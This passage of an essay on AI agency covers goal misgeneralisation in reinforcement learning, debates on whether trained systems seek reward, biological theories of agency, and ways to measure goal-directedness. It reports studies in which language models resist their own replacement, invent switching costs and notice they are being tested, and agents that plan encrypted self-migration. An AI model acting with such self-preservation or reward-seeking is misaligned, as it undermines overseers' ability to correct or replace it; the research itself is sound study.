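On Butlin's account, an RL system acts for the sake of greater reward. The plankton example suggests another possibility, that the system tracks something that merely correlated with reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in RL. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

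Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward correctly specified the coin as the goal, but nothing in training distinguished getting the coin from going right.

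The researchers then checked what the agent was heading for. CoinRun agents have two trained components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

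In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys as a goal, though they were originally useful only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback.

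More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information there.

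But a small share of informative levels isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In a similar maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1% of levels.

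They also proved that rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the corner perfectly loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct it.

Their remedy uses regret, which is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent actually gets. A second process looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. The strongest version worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was informative. But it used the best possible return in each level, which developers normally wouldn't know. With estimated returns, the method did worse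 than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare cases that matter.

Researchers should be cautious about describing what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simpler maze. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels, but when tested with a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem.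 The channel an agent used explained a good part of its apparent preference for colour or shape, but not all.

Agents can learn largely consistent preferences even when training doesn't require them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score for each agent, assuming that the agent was more likely to choose objects with higher scores. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

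Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after training on a second target. For example, if both targets had the same shape, the preference for that shape grew stronger and the agent learned to value the new colour less. Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco's result, so neither pattern is likely to be a general rule. These were small networks in simple mazes, and each agent was trained with only one random seed. But the results are evidence against assuming that the latest reward replaces what a system pursued before.

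### Whether systems come to seek reward itself

None of these agents seems to have wanted reward itself. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should expect this, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these needn't represent reward at all.

He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at the time, so each press reinforces those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its behaviour. If it has come to care about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so could make it care about the button instead and stop putting rubbish away.

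Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red one in training, a system that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. The mathematical guarantees that RL finds the policy with the most reward don't show otherwise, because they assume that the learner explores enough to discover every large reward. A learner that never encounters a reward doesn't learn to seek it, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to seek cocaine.

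Turner later limited the post's argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's choices directly and don't use a model of the environment to plan. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* pointed out that a program that searches possible futures for the highest reward does maximise reward directly, and that systems like AlphaGo combine such a search with learned habits.

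The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more general objection in the comments on Turner's post. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first approach. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most likely when what is rewarded always differs slightly from the task. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will like.

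Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that a system might adopt the task as its goal early, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Training can also favour a policy that gets slightly less reward, for example because developers penalise complexity.

Turner is right that selection for reward doesn't guarantee a desire for reward, but Christiano's objection depends instead on whether the system can predict what its trainers will reward, and on how often that differs from doing the task. The mouse experiments suggest that frequency matters, since the mouse kept its substitute goal when exceptions were rare and lost it when they were common. If the same holds for capable models, training that often rewards something other than doing the task would push them toward seeking reward.

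As with the driving planner, behaviour during training may not reveal which motive training selected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that seeking reward, following a patchwork of learned patterns and pursuing an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that RL favours. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, cautions that such analysis leaves out how reflection might change a system's motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple, but says that several similar goals fit equally well. Experiments on language models can test some of these possibilities against each other.

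### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Much of this debate draws on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and love rather than how many descendants they have. Turner uses this example, as do Langosco and colleagues. This single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that selecting for an outcome always produces something that pursues it. Using it to predict what training will do is riskier, because evolution and training are different processes.

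Natural selection makes a trait more common in a population when organisms with that trait leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes a single system. It calculates which small change to each weight would improve the result and changes all the weights together. It can preserve a feature that happens to be useful without comparing it with an alternative. The outer loop that Krueger and colleagues used is closer to natural selection.

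Evolution shaped human goals indirectly. Genes build a brain, which then learns during life from signals such as the taste of food. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the network's behaviour, with no separate lifetime of learning in between. So we can't infer from the human case how often gradient descent will produce a goal that departs from the training objective. Developers can also add informative training examples and resume training when they find a mistake, which nobody did for our ancestors.

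The comparison is also poor evidence that RL systems won't care about reward. As Byrnes pointed out, the brain learns from a complicated mixture of rewards involving things such as hunger, sex and friendship, rather than from genetic fitness. A better comparison would be how much people care about pleasure, and Turner granted that many people seem to value this kind of reward weakly and a few strongly. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have favoured those who deliberately pursued it. But a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about reward before RL begins, and Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed that case.

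The fact that evolved animals want to survive is also weak evidence that trained systems will. Animals generally have to stay alive to reproduce, so natural selection has favoured survival in every lineage. A network's weights remain on disk whether or not the network tries to protect them, and gradient descent favours self-preservation only if that behaviour, or something that leads to it, improves results during training.

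## Does an agent have to keep itself in existence?

An animal that stops eating dies. Some biologists and philosophers think animals have goals of their own, and machines don't, because the risk of death makes some outcomes good or bad for the animal itself. If they are right, this risk explains where an organism's goals come from, which feedback alone could not explain. Their view also implies that a language-model agent, however capable, pursues only other people's goals unless its own existence depends on what it does.

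### How a living thing could set its own standards

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the organisation of living things autopoiesis, which means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. If either fails, the other soon fails too. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars instead of its own components and relies on outsiders to repair its walls.

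In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) follow the philosopher Álvaro Moreno in holding that an agent must change its surroundings to its own benefit as well as maintain itself. Eating another organism is one example of such a change.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into three conditions. The first is individuality, which requires a system to create the distinction between itself and its environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A robot holds together mechanically, but what counts as working properly still depends on its designer. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress by making its own boundary.

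Their next condition, interactional asymmetry, requires an agent to be the source of its activity rather than something pushed around by forces. The agent doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind and steers with tiny movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistics could identify the source by showing that changes in the system come before changes in its environment. They think the agent as a whole has to drive the action. That would presumably exclude a Parkinson's tremor, which starts inside the body but isn't something the patient does.

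The last condition is normativity, meaning that the system regulates its activity by norms and so can do well or badly. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts how it interacts with its environment, which helps to keep it going. The norms come from this self-maintenance. A bacterium that runs out of sugar will eventually fall apart, so swimming away from sugar is a mistake for it, whether or not anyone is watching. By contrast, no room temperature is better or worse for a thermostat. Soto and Sonnenschein make the same point by citing the biologist Xavier Bichat's remark that rocks and planets don't get ill.

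These norms depend on how the organism works now, whereas a selected function depends on what happened to its ancestors. The swamp replica would start breathing and digesting at once, so it would seem to meet all three conditions even while Butlin would not yet count it as an agent.

### Could a machine meet the conditions?

Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that artificial agency is unlikely. They argue that in nature only organisms have agency, and that the simplest agent is a cell. Viruses don't qualify, because they can do nothing without a host. They also argue that an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware, and that it would be unclear whether the system or its creator should judge if its actions had succeeded. They think a machine that seems to act for itself is expressing the agency of the people who built it.

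Soto and Sonnenschein also give two more general reasons. One is that organisms always come from earlier organisms, which would rule out the swamp replica as well as machines. The other is that life depends on the particular materials it is made of. A hammer can be steel or wood, and the same software can run on different computers, but they hold that what an organism does is inseparable from its proteins and membranes.

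The argument about materials is the weakest part of Soto and Sonnenschein's case. People live for years with metal heart valves, so at least some functions of an organism survive a change of material. Finding agency only in cells so far doesn't show that it requires cells. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition Soto and Sonnenschein use, stated that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the definition's three conditions don't mention being alive.

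Their claim about reproduction also needs qualifying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) showed that very small language models can reproduce, that their offspring can also reproduce and inherit changes, and that selection can improve them. Hintze argues that a language model can therefore meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction with inherited variation. The models relied on other software to run and train them, but Hintze compares this to a virus relying on its host and points out that no organism is fully self-sufficient. Humans, for example, must get essential amino acids from food.

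For large models, this kind of reproduction is still too expensive. A large model could copy its weights exactly, but without variation the copies wouldn't evolve. Hintze thinks being alive would matter for questions about a system's agency and moral status, and warns that evolving systems could compete for resources in ways that are hard to foresee. But a system can replicate without pursuing anything. Viruses reproduce and evolve, yet Soto and Sonnenschein deny that they are agents. Evolution might eventually give language models goals, but their ability to reproduce wouldn't be enough to show that they had any.

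Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Soto and Sonnenschein that present machines work toward goals that people assign, but thinks this could change. Evolution produced bacteria that maintain themselves long before it produced much intelligence, so a machine might also become a self-maintaining agent without being intelligent. If a simple robot could gather its own energy and build its own replacements, it might spread like an invasive species. Hossaini therefore recommends engineering standards to stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use to look for early signs of agency. No such robot exists, so the argument is about what to watch for. It does show that testing for self-maintenance could identify quite different machines as dangerous than testing for intelligence would.

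One can also resist Soto and Sonnenschein's conclusion by treating self-maintenance as a matter of degree. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues against using definitions to sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is all or nothing. His colleague Henry Potter wants researchers to develop measures of its different dimensions. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) similarly traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, the simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy.

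Treating self-maintenance as a matter of degree fits the facts about dependence better than drawing a sharp line. A program that earns money to pay for its own computing does more to keep itself running than one whose owner pays the bill, but far less than a bacterium does, since people make its chips and generate its power. Talk of degrees can mislead, though, because a system may have some of the ingredients of agency without being even slightly an agent, just as the wingless dinosaurs from which birds descended had some of what flight requires but could not fly at all.

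### Whether biological agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), who make the comparison with flight in *Biological agency*, call biological agency an empty concept with no research programme. They argue for two kinds of goal-directedness. The first consists of adaptations, such as foraging or fighting infection, which are explained by natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it has produced. The second depends on mental representations of goals and occurs only in animals with complex nervous systems. They think this leaves nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals for biological agency to explain.

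DiFrisco and Gawne use wound healing as an example. Biologists explain it by signalling molecules that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing predicts nothing further and doesn't help explain why healing sometimes goes wrong and produces a tumour. DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that an organism as a whole causes what its parts do. Experimenters can't test this, because they can't disturb the whole without disturbing some part or property of it.

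They mainly criticize the work of the biologist Sonia Sultan and others, who hold that agency explains things that mechanisms and natural selection do not. They object less to theories of self-maintenance. They accept that the parts of a cell depend on one another and keep the cell going, and say only that biologists can describe this without the word "agency".

But another of their examples is a serious problem for those theories. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards, whereas males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. If all of an animal's norms came from its own survival, this behaviour would be a catastrophic mistake. It makes sense only because it produces offspring. A defender could reply that the lineage persists rather than the individual, but then natural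 selection explains the goal.

Sultan replied, in Quanta Magazine's essay, that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She regards agency as the outcome of ordinary physical processes, without conscious desire or intention, and thinks researchers can test how widespread it is. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. In Ball's view, agency is something for biologists to explain, and was never meant as an alternative to mechanistic explanations. Photosynthesis consists entirely of light absorption and a series of chemical reactions, but nobody concludes that the concept is empty. Natural selection gave animals hunger, but biologists still have to find out how hunger works. Selection may also explain why hares flee from foxes, but not why a particular hare turned left.

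Ball's reply shows that agency can be real even if mechanisms produce it. It doesn't show that the concept helps biologists discover anything, which was the other half of the criticism. Quanta Magazine's essay is sympathetic to agency but concedes that no proper theory of it exists yet. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, finds a similar gap in the self-maintenance account, which places agency among physical causes but doesn't make it necessary for explanation. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and can suggest hypotheses, but risk leaving things out.

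For machines, it matters more that goal-directedness and self-maintenance can each occur without the other. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air, but it can't do anything to counter a draught. The target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues discussed corrects its course until it hits a ship, and the impact destroys it. A supporter of Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the torpedo's goal belongs to the navy that fired it. That may be right, but the torpedo is just as dangerous to the ship whoever the goal belongs to.

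### Two routes to self-preservation

A system might try to keep itself running for two different reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that survival is the source of an organism's norms, so food is good because it helps the organism survive. A system with some other goal could try to survive only because survival is useful for achieving that goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would tend to protect themselves for this second reason, since a system that has stopped can do little to achieve its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2014, and AI researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence.

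The unattended delivery van shows how the second route works. Suppose its planner cares only about the number of parcels that arrive. The value it places on avoiding shutdown is then

value of staying on = parcels delivered if it runs − parcels delivered if it stops

If a planner would deliver 500 more parcels and nobody would take over from it, staying on is worth 500 parcels. If a replacement would deliver 480 in the same period, staying on is worth only 20. If a faster replacement would deliver 520, staying on is worth −20, and the planner has a reason to step aside. Whether even a strongly goal-directed system tries to preserve itself therefore depends on what it expects to happen after it stops and how far ahead it looks.

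The two routes lead to different behaviour in several situations.

| Situation | If survival is the source of its norms | If it cares only about parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A better planner will take over the same deliveries | It still has a reason to resist | It has a reason to accept |
| The last parcel has arrived and no more will come | It looks for ways to keep going | It has no further use for survival |
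| Delivering a parcel will wreck the van for good | It refuses | It compares that parcel with the ones it would lose |

The second route requires a goal, a time horizon long enough for shutdown to matter, and some ability to predict or learn what shutdown would do. It doesn't require a metabolism or a boundary that the system makes for itself. So a machine could still resist being switched off even if Soto and Sonnenschein are right that machines will not have norms of their own.

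A language model could also defend itself for neither reason. Its training text includes many people and fictional machines that want to survive, and it might be continuing that kind of story or playing a role the prompt gave it. To separate these possibilities, experimenters have to vary what they tell the model about its successor, its task and its role.

### A test with two roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 language models the same decision in two roles. In one, the model was the deployed system and had to say whether a candidate should replace it. In the other, it was the candidate. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios, each with scores on three to five standard tests. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points.

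A model might reasonably think that a small improvement isn't worth the trouble of switching, but it should then think so whether it is the old system or the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model favors itself in both roles, recommending the old system when it is the old one and the new system when it is the new one. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models did this extremely rarely.

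Thirteen of the 23 models had self-preservation rates above 40%. The highest rate was 77.7%, for the version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. General ability didn't predict the rate. GPT-5.2 scored highest on a test of difficult science questions and had a rate of 61.3%, while its predecessor GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%. Models with high rates often invented switching costs when they were the deployed system and dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate to replace it.

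A neutral version, in which the model compared two other systems, helps show which role distorted the decision. When the improvement was small, the open model gpt-oss-20b usually chose to keep the old system in the neutral version, so some of the inconsistency there came from the model favoring itself as the candidate. When the improvement was larger, it chose the candidate in the neutral version. Across the models with the highest rates, decisions made in the deployed role agreed only weakly with the neutral ones or tended to go against them.

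More reasoning usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. But some models noticed they were being tested, so they may have worked out what answer the researchers wanted. The wording of the prompt also affected the bias, as these results for two versions of Qwen3-30B show.

| Added to the prompt | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
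|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues present their test as evidence about instrumental convergence, but the results don't fit that explanation well. If a model's goal were to give the company the best system, it should accept a better one, as the van's planner does. A drive to survive doesn't explain the candidate's behaviour either, because the candidate isn't facing shutdown. Much of the bias looks like advocacy, since many models argue for whichever side they are given. The researchers themselves say that the rate measures preferences and not the motives behind them.

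A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. In another experiment, the researchers told models their real names and showed them the published scores of real competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores, in 51–100% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%.

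The bias could still matter in practice. When the researchers described the deployed model as a security risk that wrote malicious or vulnerable code more often, the rates for six open models still ranged from 30.8% to 78.4%. A company that asks a model whether to replace that model may get bad advice, whether the bias comes from a wish to survive or loyalty to a role.

### Six agents that had to pay to keep running

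In the two-role test, nothing happened to a model that lost. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents something closer to a metabolism. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without giving them a task. Each agent had a long-term memory and could use tools, send messages and publish online, and a timer woke it at intervals. Every call to its language model cost money from the agent's budget, which started at $600. If the budget ran out, the agent would stop for good, which the researchers counted as death.

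The agents ran on models from several companies, including Claude, Gemini and GPT. Experience changed their stored memories and instructions rather than the networks' weights. They could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act, and the scaffold fed those files back to them each time they started up. Masumori and colleagues see this as a limited form of self-reconstruction, but they don't claim that the agents were alive or autopoietic.

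At first, the agents almost always acted only in reply to people or to each other. Their software included default instructions that each agent was a personal assistant with no independent goals, that it should not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power, and that it should preferably stay silent when it had nothing to do. In late April, the researchers removed these defaults and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also changed the speaker labels in the agents' records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". The agents' spontaneous activity then rose steeply.

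Some of the agents' responses to the budget resemble self-maintenance. Early on, the timer woke one agent, which later named itself sami, every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its self-description around a message to the next self that would wake. When mass posting brought little response, the agents moved to writing that was more their own and to building relationships. They also learned some caution. After one agent accepted a credential from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact.

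The group then designed a system in which agents vouched for one another's identity, and a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent whose host machine had failed. The agents also produced essays, websites and more than a thousand pieces of music. Between early April and mid-May, each agent's individual work became easier to distinguish from the others', although their conversations stayed similar.

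None of the agents earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, enough to cover eight hours of the allowance. It was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and the fact that the internet is built for human users. They observe that language models competently solve problems people give them but are much worse at finding the problems they would have to solve to keep themselves going.

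It is hard to tell how much the threat of running out of money contributed to these results. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They had no comparison group with the same instructions and an unlimited budget, or with the same budget and the original instructions. Spontaneous activity rose after a new prompt told the agents to think of themselves as living things, and the researchers accept that this change plausibly caused much of the rise. They also counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, so messages triggered by the timer could count.

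Throughout the project, people opened accounts, repaired failures and added new tools and processes, often at the agents' request. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and several discussed the research. An agent that knows this may talk about survival because its context suggests the topic.

The budget is also a poor substitute for the risk of dying. A starving animal dies whatever anyone decides, but the researchers wrote the rule that an empty budget meant death, and they relaxed it when the agents couldn't meet it. The first sale came about five weeks later, when the agents no longer had to earn anything to keep running. The agents' standard therefore came from outside them, like the setting on a thermostat.

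Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts by the agents to seize resources or escape containment. They don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because they monitored the agents, controlled their money and could halt any of them. The agents acted for weeks without assigned tasks and changed their methods when something failed, while people paid for their survival. This is some evidence that a system can behave like an agent over long periods without maintaining itself.

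## How can an observer tell whether a machine is pursuing a goal?

It is hard to show that a machine is pursuing a goal because an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising something. For example, an observer could say that a rock in a field has the goal of staying where it is. More formally, an observer can take whatever a system did and define a utility function that gives 1 for exactly that sequence of actions and 0 for everything else. The system has then maximised its utility, but the goal is useless for prediction because the observer had to see the behaviour before defining the goal.

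The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that rules out such empty goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that Dennett thought people are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict a system's behaviour from its physics or its design. A thermostat's design is so simple that saying it wants the room at 20 °C adds little to the prediction. Nobody can follow every calculation of a chess program, but anyone who assumes it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

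Dennett's standard leaves open whether a system really has the goal. Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology state objective facts, express a human bias, or serve as useful shorthand. Biologists may say, for example, that a female rat kills malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This may help explain why the behaviour evolved even if no rat ever has such a thought. Okasha also separates what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. Behaviour may be our usual evidence for a goal even if having one depends on an internal mechanism.

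An observer can tell whether a machine is pursuing a goal or following a learned response by seeing what it does when conditions change. Suppose a delivery van comes to a fork each morning, where the left road leads to a north depot and the right road to a south depot. Each day's parcels are at one of the depots, equally often at each, and a screen shows the van's planner which one. The planner usually takes the correct road. It may be pursuing parcels, or it may only have learned to turn left when the screen reads "north".

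### Changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists face the same ambiguity with a rat that presses a lever for food, and they resolve it with a procedure called outcome devaluation. After training, they make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, or by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride, as in the classic experiments that *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reviews. They then record whether the rat still presses the lever when pressing delivers no food, so that the rat can't learn from new meals that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

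Once the food has been devalued, a rat that presses for the food should press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. Animals often carry on after extensive training, so practice can make behaviour less goal-directed without making it less successful. The difference also has a basis in the brain, since animals' actions remain sensitive to devaluation when experimenters disrupt a region called the dorsolateral striatum. This is some evidence that the distinction between goal and habit is more than an observer's way of describing behaviour.

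The van's owner could run this test by telling the planner that customers have cancelled all of the day's parcels. A planner that pursues deliveries should keep the van in the garage. One that has only a habit will send it out anyway, and so will a simple Q-learner, because its stored values change only when it experiences a new result.

However, a system can pass this test without planning. Some learners store a prediction of where each action leads and combine it with what those places are currently worth:

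value of an action = sum over places of (expected future visits × current worth)

A learner that stores predictions of which places it will visit can lower the value of driving to the depot as soon as the parcels lose their worth. But if the roads change, its stored predictions will be wrong. *Predictive representations* describes experiments that exploit this weakness by changing either the rewards or the routes to them. A learner with stored predictions should cope better with the change in rewards, whereas habit learners and full planners should each respond the same way to both changes.

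Language models raise a further difficulty. A model that reads about cancelled parcels may stay in the garage only because drivers in its training text would. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss a similar problem. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. They distinguish between describing a state to a machine and producing it through the consequences of the machine's own actions. The van's owner could use consequences by loading parcels at the garage for a few days and having customers refuse them, without saying that parcels are worthless. If the planner then stopped driving to the depots, that would be better evidence of a goal.

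### Changing what the actions do

An experimenter can change which action produces an outcome instead of changing what the outcome is worth. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its behaviour differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

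Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares of ice. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses to go left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, these chances would swap. A mouse that knew this and wanted the cheese would start choosing left.

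Further experiments can show which outcomes matter to the mouse for their own sake. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

In the van example, suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that the left one now leads south. The table shows how three planners would respond if they were told about each change but had no chance to practise.

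| How the planner chooses | Customers cancel the parcels | Roadworks swap the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit that links each screen message to a turn | Sets off anyway | Goes to the wrong depot |
| Stored predictions of where each road leads | Stays in the garage | Goes to the wrong depot |
| Search over an up-to-date map | Stays in the garage | Takes the other road |

With practice, the first two planners might also learn the new roads, so whether a system passes depends on what one counts as part of it. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, they say that in RL a trained policy with fixed weights generally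 fails, while the training process passes. Butlin, by contrast, counts the fixed policy as an agent because of how it learned.

A language model with fixed weights may still pass, because it can read about the roadworks in its prompt and choose a different road. A failure is harder to interpret, because the proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that they know about each change and respond optimally. A planner with parcels as its goal would still take the wrong road if it misread the notice.

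### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's standard into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They begin with a possible goal and work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision,

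MEG = max over β of E[log p(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where p(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × U(a, s)). Here n is the number of options, U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and E is an average over what the system actually does. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose the van takes the correct road on 80% of mornings, and that U is 1 for reaching the right depot and −1 for reaching the wrong one. The best-fitting model is also right 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing between two roads gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The van's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A van that was always right would get the maximum of 0.69. A van that was always wrong would get the same score, because MEG reflects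 how unlikely the results are to be an accident, although one could give such a van a negative score instead.

This method avoids assigning empty goals, like the rock's, if the utility depends on states of the world, such as which depot the van reaches. If the utility can depend directly on the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

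"Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports a test of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well pursuing a goal explains an agent's behavior, on an agent crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell toward zero as the agent's moves were made more random. It also fell when the target area was enlarged, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent was heading for the nearest part of the target, and that narrower goal explained its moves better than the one the experiment specified.

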